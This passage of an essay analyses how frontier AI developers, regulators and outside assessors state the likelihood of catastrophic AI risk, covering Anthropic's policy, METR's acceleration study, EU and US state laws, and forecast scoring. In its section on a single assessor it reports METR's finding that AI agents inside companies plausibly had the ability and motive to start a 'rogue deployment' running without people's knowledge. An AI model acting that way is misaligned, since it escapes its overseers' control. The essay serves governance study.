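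Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections. Mowshowitz also reports that Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic thinks the new policy keeps the main aims of the old one: pushing the company to reduce risks, trying out safety practices, and building agreement about the dangers.

Mowshowitz disagrees. He argues that a company can always convince itself that a release is justified if the release matters enough. The old levels were meant to make Anthropic keep its word when that became hard, or admit that it had not. He also fears that a company that has stopped planning for a pause won't be able to carry one out.

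His claim that "nothing" in the new policy is a commitment goes too far, because Anthropic must still publish the reports. The reports have also given outsiders evidence to examine, including the changed ratings and the staff survey that METR criticised. But a report can describe a danger accurately without obliging the company to act on it.

Anthropic's argument about competitors supports flexibility in what a company does, not vagueness about what it believes. A developer could write, "We put the yearly risk at 0.5%, and we will continue because stopping would leave the field to less careful rivals." That states the risk precisely without making a promise. Another could write, "We will stop if the risk becomes unacceptable." That sounds like a firm promise, but nobody can tell when it applies. A regulator would learn more from the first statement. Publishing it might damage the company's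 reputation, but fear of that damage is unrelated to whether the science is ready.

Later revisions confirm that a framework's wording can become more precise without its commitments becoming stronger. Two months after the rewrite, Anthropic made its threshold for faster AI progress more precise, although the policy as a whole had become less binding.

### A threshold with a number in it

That threshold is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two ordinary years. As Zinner notes, the trend must also seem likely to lead to even faster progress, and the threshold applies if Anthropic observes such a doubling or expects one. Few conditions in any framework are as exact, yet in November 2026 informed people disagreed about whether Anthropic had met the threshold.

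The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed around 15 staff. It relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. According to Mowshowitz's account of the study on thezvi, the models' scores had grown since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

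The interval around the estimate of 1.9 includes 2, so the measurement alone cannot settle whether the pace has doubled. A company would act on this result if its rule is to act unless it can rule out a doubling, but not if its rule is to act only when its best estimate reaches 2.

The table puts METR's result beside Anthropic's statements, as Zinner, Mowshowitz and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) report them.

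| Date in 2026 | Source of the claim | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report | Acceleration "by less than a factor of 2" |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| By early November | System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 times |
| 5 November | METR's study | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
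| 10 November | Anthropic's amended prospectus | Threshold met, because of expected future models and the overall rate of progress |

#### What to measure

Part of the rise from 1.7 to 1.9 occurred because METR included new, unreleased Anthropic models that the Haiku estimate left out. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no lasting change in pace.

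The index also covers only some kinds of work. METR warned that progress might have sped up on well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade, but less on messy ones. Other measures could give different answers. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, examined four measures of AI capability across the field and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. In late November, OpenAI proposed using perplexity, according to *AI #196* on Mowshowitz's blog thezvi. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so a falling figure means improvement. If OpenAI reported a doubling in perplexity terms and Anthropic reported one on its index, the two claims might describe different amounts of progress.

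"Doubling" could also refer to how much researchers get done. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and he assumed the code was as good as before. Some of his colleagues disagreed.

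Researchers would have to speed up far more than that to double overall progress, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from both computing power and better methods. If each had supplied half of past progress and computing power kept growing at the old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the rate of improvement in methods takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates that this tripling would take about four to nine times as much labour.

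Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. Still, Anthropic could have reported a speedup of 2 or 12 that autumn, depending on whether it measured its models or asked its staff.

#### Which baseline

METR compared the current pace mainly with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with the fastest extended progress seen without significant help from AI. METR acknowledged that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent acceleration look larger.

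Suppose an index rose by 14 points a year in the comparison period and now rises by 27, which is 1.9 times as fast. If the index once rose by 18 points a year for a sustained period, the current pace is only 1.5 times as fast as it was then, although the current models are the same in both comparisons.

#### How much to attribute to AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Its best guess, with a lot of uncertainty, was that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On that estimate, AI contributed 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. That would not meet a threshold that required AI alone to double the pace of progress. Anthropic's policy requires only that automation plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling.

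The cause may also have changed over time. Epoch AI attributed the acceleration it found to an advance in method: reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. METR likewise thought that causes other than AI assistance had played a large role in late 2025. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarises METR's argument that more staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. Readers cannot check most of this reasoning because Anthropic removed it from the public version.

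#### Observed or expected

Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. She works at METR but was writing for herself and had not seen the private evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it only plausible that the models of 15 July had crossed the threshold, and Zinner said most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. METR also agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. Crossing the threshold would therefore not have shown that a catastrophe was likely.

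Five days after METR published, Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models. The policy allows this. Using forecasts avoids waiting for benchmark results that arrive after the research has sped up. But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement, and Anthropic did not say which models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. Forecasts for future models were among the evidence it had removed from METR's study.

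On 5 November, McCandlish wrote that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stood relative to its policy, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That analysis does not seem to have appeared yet, and Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. In the prospectus, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications", so the exact threshold had not led to a specific response.

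Precise numbers were still useful. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from the figures in Anthropic's private August report. The public report's "less than a factor of 2" was consistent with that, but also with 1.1. Publishing 1.97 would have shown readers nearly three months earlier how close the acceleration was to the threshold. Because the policy contained a number, people could argue about specific choices of measure, baseline and cause. If Anthropic had promised to act on "dramatic" acceleration, people would first have had to argue about what "dramatic" meant.

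### Between a phrase and a figure

A developer can state a risk more precisely than a verbal phrase allows without publishing a single exact figure. Suppose its best estimate of a risk is 0.2% a year, and it thinks anything from 0.05% to 1% is plausible. It could report this in at least five ways.

| Design | Example |
|---|---|
| A term with a range | "Very low (0.1% to 1% a year)" |
| A range with separate confidence | "0.05% to 1% a year; our confidence is low because we have few realistic tests" |
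| An order of magnitude | "Roughly 1 in 1,000 a year" |
| A ranking against the previous report | "About twice as high as in our last report" |
| A private figure | "Very low; an outside reviewer has examined our estimate" |

Adding a numerical range to each term would be the smallest change for a company that already publishes ratings, and experiments on readers support putting the numbers in the sentence. The range would also stop the company from changing what "very low" means without saying so. The main drawback is that readers would not see changes within the range. The risk could rise sixfold, from 0.15% to 0.9%, without changing the rating.

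Stating a probability to the nearest power of ten distinguishes 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000, which the standard verbal scales do not. It also avoids implying that the evidence can distinguish 0.2% from 0.3%, which matters when consulting different experts can change an estimate tenfold. But "roughly 1 in 1,000" then covers everything from about 0.03% to 0.3%, so a company that started near the bottom of that range could double its risk every year for three years without having to change the published figure.

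Stating confidence separately would have avoided the confusion over Anthropic's higher misalignment rating in August 2026. But a company that does this must also say whether its range already includes doubts about its method, or readers may count those doubts twice. METR handled this well by giving 1.5 to 2.8 as the statistical interval for benchmark growth, then adding that it would not be surprised if the true value for the acceleration as a whole were closer to 1.3 or 3.

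Ranking a risk against the previous report can be useful even when nobody trusts the absolute estimates, because an error that scales both estimates equally leaves their ratio unchanged. Anthropic used a ranking in April, when it called the risk from Mythos Preview "higher than for previous models". But "twice as high" could mean a rise from 0.001% to 0.002% or from 1% to 2%, so readers can't use two companies' rankings to tell which is more dangerous. Comparing every report with the same early one, as well as with the previous one, would help readers notice a slow rise. The company would also have to correct any mistake it later found in the earlier estimate.

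Giving precise figures to a reviewer privately protects trade secrets and lets someone outside the company test its claims. METR could calculate 1.97 only because it had seen the private report. Collman and colleagues suggest a stronger version as a fallback, with closed sessions for auditors and regulators who can recognise weak estimates and stop dangerous research. METR has no power to stop research. It takes no payment for its evaluations, but it depends on the companies for access.

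The terms of a review also affect how much the public learns. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication or remove any passage, though Anthropic removed nothing. For the study of research speed, METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic also refused a few of METR's requests for data. The Indian Express reported that METR wrote that the public therefore had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". If a different reviewer examined each company in private, readers would also have to guess whether the reviewers had applied the same standard.

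McCandlish defended the removals by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up their research. That is a reasonable argument for hiding what makes research faster, but it doesn't justify hiding an estimate of the chance of harm. A competitor could not train a better model by learning that Anthropic put a risk at 0.2%. A company could publish the estimate and show the calculation privately to a reviewer.

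## Laws, standards and outside reviewers that could impose common language

A company can publish a precise estimate on its own, but readers can compare estimates only if companies describe the same harm in the same terms. The European Union's Code of Practice and state laws in California, New York and Illinois could require companies to do this. The Code calls for a probability but lets developers give it in words. The state laws define a catastrophe in numbers but do not call for an estimate of how likely it is.

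### The European Code of Practice

Companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models have extra duties under the EU's AI Act, which they can meet by following the voluntary Code. The European Commission says the Code's safety and security chapter is relevant to only a small number of providers. The experts who led the drafting assumed about 5 to 15, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

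Signatories to the Code must estimate the probability and severity of harm for each large-scale risk they identify. The estimate may be "quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative". Following the Code's examples, one company could write "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", while another could give a 0.1% to 1% chance of €1 billion to €10 billion in damage, an expected loss of €1 million to €100 million. Both would comply, but nobody could calculate an expected loss from the first company's answer.

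Signatories must also set measurable risk tiers in advance, based on what models can do, and explain how they use them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Estimates of risk are optional, so OpenAI can follow the Code with tiers that contain no probabilities. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that each provider chooses how much risk to accept, but must do so before it decides on a release. Two companies could therefore set very different limits.

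Before releasing a model, a signatory must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. The report includes the risk estimates, the reasons for considering the risks acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. It must also compare the model's risk when safeguards are in place to its risk when testers have drawn out as much of its ability as they can. An official could then see how much a low rating depends on the safeguards. A signatory must normally update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months and record what changed and why.

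The AI Office sees these reports with only the redactions that national security laws require, while the public gets summaries where necessary. Officials could therefore compare companies much earlier than outsiders could. Even officials would have trouble comparing the probabilities, because the Code does not say what period an estimate should cover.

The drafters wanted the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years, and the AI Office to publish guidance in the meantime. The AI Office could use that guidance to ask for yearly probabilities without changing the Code.

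### California, New York and Illinois

California's law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases where the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escapes its developer's or user's control, or carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the enacted text in a database of AI laws.

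The law sets no probability threshold for a "foreseeable and material" risk. If a company estimates a 0.01% chance that its model will help to kill 60 people, the law does not settle whether that risk is material.

The definition does include a partial baseline, because it excludes risk from information that anyone could find in a similar form somewhere other than an AI model, such as in a library book. Risk from information available only from AI models still counts, so a developer cannot discount it because competitors' models already provide the same information. A marginal-risk comparison with those competitors would discount it.

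California's legislators wrote that the public needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but they standardised the simpler facts, such as the release date, languages and intended uses that every developer must state for a new model. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. They carry out these assessments under their own frameworks and can describe the results in their own terms.

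The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A number is easier to challenge than an undefined "very low", but the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that published an honest estimate and kept a record of its method would therefore probably have a good defence. This weakens the objection that numbers invite lawsuits, at least under this law.

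New York used the same definition of catastrophic risk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a law firm's summary, calls the two states' requirements for frameworks and transparency reports identical. The wording differs slightly, as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to describe their practices "in detail". Neither state requires developers to give a probability.

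New York has a clearer way to add a probability requirement. Its RAISE Act, which the New York State Senate lists as taking effect on 1 January 2027, creates an office in the state's financial regulator to administer it. The office can adopt rules to implement the Act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. It will also prescribe a form on which large developers disclose their owners and contact details. The office might be able to prescribe a similar form for risk summaries, though a developer could argue that requiring a probability goes beyond the Act.

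Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which closely tracks the definitions and structure of the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The law also sets requirements for publishing the audit results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

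According to the law firm Akerman, the auditors will check whether a developer follows its own stated protocols. How much an audit reveals about risk therefore depends on what the company has promised. If a framework only requires staff to rate each risk "low", "medium" or "high", an auditor can confirm that they did so. If it also defines "low" as 0.1% to 1% a year and requires staff to record their calculation, the auditor can check whether the calculation supports the rating.

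A company could make its own verbal scale legally enforceable by defining it in its framework, but it would take on a duty that competitors avoid by leaving terms such as "low" undefined. In New York, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The table shows which parts of a risk statement the rules specify. Illinois belongs in the last column to the extent that it follows the other two states.

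| Part | EU Code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A list of specified risks, plus others the developer identifies | Help with weapons, unsupervised attacks or crimes, or escape from control |
| Severity | Developer must estimate it, with no common cut-off | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Systems | One model, or several in a joint report | Each new model, with separate summaries for internal use |
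| Period | Not fixed | Not fixed |
| Baseline | Not fixed | Excludes information available outside AI models |
| Safeguards | Compares risk with safeguards to the fully tested model | Developer describes them, with no required comparison |
| Likelihood | Required, in words or numbers | Not required |
| Confidence | Explanation of uncertainties, but no common scale | Not required |

The two approaches would work better together. A developer could use the American definition of severity in its European estimate and specify a time period. For example, it might write, "We put the yearly chance of contributing to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people at 0.1% to 1%." That would still leave out many things a regulator cares about, such as the difference between 60 deaths and 60 million, so the statement would also need an estimate for a higher level of harm.

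### International standards and the Frontier Model Forum

California and New York require each large developer to describe how its framework incorporates international standards and agreed industry best practices. If a standards body published a scale of likelihood terms for AI, these laws would already require every large developer to say how it used the scale.

Existing standards do not contain such a scale. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares the main international risk management standards with the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta, chosen because they were among the longest established. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative produced the paper with contributors from SaferAI and several other organisations.

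The standards define risk differently. ISO 31000, the general standard, defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". ISO 14971, for medical devices, defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Under the first definition, a company could count a delayed product as a risk. The second is much closer to what readers want from a risk statement.

The standards are useful mainly as a list of questions. ISO/IEC 23894, which applies ISO 31000 to AI, tells an organisation to consider how it will define and measure likelihood and consequences and keep its measurements consistent. An AI company that followed this advice would have to decide what "very low" means, but another company could follow it and choose a different meaning.

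Ziosi and colleagues found that the frameworks rarely connected their thresholds to likelihood or severity. It was also unclear whether a company's levels represented the same risk across different dangers. For example, Anthropic then had a fourth level for weapons and another for automated research, but nothing showed that the two represented equal risk. Ziosi and colleagues recommended that future standards explicitly link thresholds to likelihood and severity, so that readers could interpret each level as a level of risk. They also wanted developers that use marginal risk to name the baseline.

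Two rules from older standards would help with problems in current risk reports. ISO/IEC Guide 51, on safety, calls for evaluating risk both before and after protective measures. ISO 14971 lets a manufacturer reuse the risk analysis of a similar device only after working out how the differences might create hazards. In February, Anthropic judged that its other models posed a risk similar to or lower than that of Claude Opus 4.6. Under a rule equivalent to ISO 14971's, it would have had to compare the models systematically first.

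Companies also differ in which dangers they assess. In 2025, OpenAI and Meta each assessed a danger only if it was plausible, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. OpenAI also required it to be measurable. A danger that nobody could measure might therefore receive a rating from Meta but not from OpenAI, and a reader could wrongly conclude from the missing rating that OpenAI had found no danger.

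The main drawback of formal standards is that they change slowly. ISO reviews its standards every five years, so a scale it published in 2027 might stay unchanged until 2032. That would matter less for likelihood terms than for capability tests, because the meaning of "0.1% to 1% a year" stays the same as models improve.

An industry body can move faster. The Frontier Model Forum has published an outline of what a framework should contain and a series of technical reports, and it has suggested that its members should agree on what "significant" uplift means. But Ziosi and colleagues, citing the Forum's own work, describe frameworks as increasingly similar in broad structure, though still different in their terms and processes. METR (2025) has published a template that any developer may copy, based mainly on the EU Code, with example wording and blank sections. A table of likelihood terms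 would fit easily into such a template, and companies that copied it would start with the same definitions, though they could still edit them.

### One assessor for several companies

Companies do not need to agree on language if an outside assessor examines all of them and describes the results in its own words. METR tried this in its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information such as how the companies used those models themselves.

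METR studied what the models could do, whether they were inclined to act against their developers' wishes, and how well the companies monitored them. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge.

Companies would struggle to produce this result themselves because none could inspect its competitors' internal models. But "plausibly" is not a term on the American, British or IPCC scales, and it could describe a 5% chance or a 60% chance. The claim also addresses ability and motive without giving the probability that agents would start such a deployment, or that a minimal one would become dangerous. An official could not tell whether it conflicts with Anthropic's "very low" rating for sabotage, because even a high chance of a minimal rogue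 deployment is compatible with a very low chance of catastrophe.

The conclusion also covers AI companies as a group, so it cannot be used to rank the four. Ranking them would require the same kind of conclusion about each company, in terms precise enough to distinguish them. If all four were rated "plausible", readers would know only that none had been cleared.

A single assessor can use the same definition of the event, the same time period and the same team of experts for every company, which removes some causes of false differences between companies.

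Unequal access can reintroduce false differences between companies. If METR read 3,000 records of agents' work at one company and 300 at another, and found no sabotage in either set, the 95% upper bounds on the share of records containing sabotage would be about 0.1% and 1%. The second company would look ten times worse only because it had shared less. A fair comparison would have to include how much each company let the assessor see.

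An assessor that depends on companies' goodwill, such as METR, cannot insist that they all give it the same access. A regulator could demand the same records from every company, but it would need staff who can interpret them. The EU chapter's drafters supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

The Future of Life Institute also applies one method to several companies in its *AI Safety Index*, but it grades their practices. In the Summer 2026 edition, OpenAI led in risk assessment because it ran a wider range of tests and worked with various outside testers. A month later, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity. Both judgements could be correct, since a company can test its models carefully and find that one of them is dangerous.

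A low grade also doesn't necessarily mean a high risk. Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek all received failing grades, with Mistral last. But a company with poor safety practices and a weak model may pose less risk of catastrophe than one with good practices and a much stronger model. The index's reviewers also consider matters such as the industry's move into military work, which they flagged as an emerging current harm. A customer could reasonably use the grades to judge how seriously a company takes safety, but not to estimate the probability of a particular disaster.

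### Scoring forecasts of smaller events

A common form for probability statements would make it easier to see that two companies disagree, but it would not show which is right, because catastrophes are too rare to test their estimates. Companies could instead forecast smaller events that will clearly happen or not happen within a few months, so that anyone could check the forecasts.

The usual measure is the Brier score. For each forecast, take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting an event that happened as 1 and one that did not as 0. Square the gap, then average the squares. In symbols, for n forecasts with probabilities p and outcomes o:

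Brier score = (1/n) × the sum of (p − o)²

A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Here is an invented company's record for three forecasts:

| Forecast | Probability | Did it happen? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our next model will reach a new risk tier by 30 June | 70% | Yes | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 |
| Outside testers will defeat our main safeguard within a month | 20% | Yes | (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 |
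| We will report a critical safety incident this year | 10% | No | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |

The average is 0.74 ÷ 3, or about 0.25, which is about the same as forecasting 50% every time. Most of the penalty comes from the second forecast, where the company was too confident in its safeguard. Three forecasts are far too few to judge a company, but one that made 50 a year would soon have a meaningful record.

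The EU Code already requires something close to the first forecast. Signatories must estimate when they expect a model to exceed the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and they may give this as a probability distribution. The Code also requires a safety margin that takes into account the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A company that has often misjudged its own models should therefore leave a wider margin. But if companies give only time ranges, nobody can calculate a Brier score from them.

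Official incident reports could help settle forecasts about the whole industry. California must publish a yearly summary of critical safety incidents from 2027, and New York from 2028. California's summary will be anonymous, so it could show whether the industry had more than ten incidents but not which companies had them.

Scores are comparable only if the companies forecast the same events. A perfect forecaster would score 0.25 on coin tosses, where the best possible forecast is 50%, but would get a better score of about 0.01 on events that each have a 1% chance. A company could therefore improve its score by choosing easy questions. A regulator could prevent this by giving every company the same list of events, which would have to exclude any that a company controls, such as the date of its next release.

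Even a good score on shared questions would show little about how well a company estimates catastrophic risk, because errors in tiny probabilities barely affect the score. If an event's true probability is p and a forecaster says q, the error adds (q − p)² to the score on average. Saying 1% when the truth is 0.1% overestimates the risk tenfold but adds only 0.000081. That is slightly less than the 0.0001 added by the trivial error of saying 51% when the truth is 50%.

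Forecasting safeguard failures and forecasting AI catastrophes may also take different skills. Staff who forecast safeguard failures get frequent feedback, so they can learn from their mistakes. Nobody gets such feedback about catastrophes, which would probably involve attackers or model behaviour that the company had not seen before. A team could therefore be very good at predicting jailbreaks and still overlook a flaw that leads to a catastrophe.

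Forecasts are most useful for checking parts of a larger estimate. If a company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic misuse assumes that attackers get past its safeguards 2% of the time, and testers succeed in 15 of 50 realistic attempts (30%), the estimate is too low unless something else offsets the error. A test result consistent with 2% would support only that assumption, not the whole estimate.

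### Who would have to adopt a common form

A useful form could be short, with one row per danger containing the eight parts of a risk statement. At least the leading developers would have to use it, and regulators would have to accept it.

The first company to report a numerical risk estimate would bear most of the commercial cost. If it reported a yearly risk of 0.5% while a more dangerous competitor still called its risk "low", it would gain credibility with specialists, but customers might well choose the competitor. This problem would mostly disappear if all developers started at once, which is a good reason for a legal rule or an agreement among them. Developers with unusually strong safeguards would then benefit because they could show that their risk was lower, while those that had relied on vague wording would lose that protection.

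With the form, regulators could see which company to question first, but they would have to defend its definitions and deal with estimates that looked more reliable than they were. They would also need to work together, because large developers will report to the AI Office in Europe, the Office of Emergency Services in California, the new office in New York and the emergency management agency in Illinois. Four different forms would create extra work without making companies' statements much easier to compare.

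California and New York both have provisions to avoid duplicate work on incident reports. Each state may let developers follow a federal rule instead of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. These provisions do not cover risk assessments, but regulators could ask legislators to extend them.

States could start by collecting probabilities confidentially. Large developers must regularly send California a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months. New York will require the same. If both states used the same form and it asked for probabilities, companies could practise giving them without alarming customers or helping competitors. Regulators would learn whether the answers were consistent enough to publish. The public would gain nothing at first, and the states might later struggle to make companies publish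 what they had been allowed to keep secret.

Outside reviewers would have an easier job because they could test the same claim at every company, but some would lose the freedom to choose their own questions.

As of December 2026, no regulator or developer appears to have committed to a common form for stating likelihood. The closest thing is OpenAI's support for the three state laws. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis for a national standard in practice, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". If other states copied the laws as they stand, developers across the country would share a definition of catastrophe but could still describe its likelihood however they liked.
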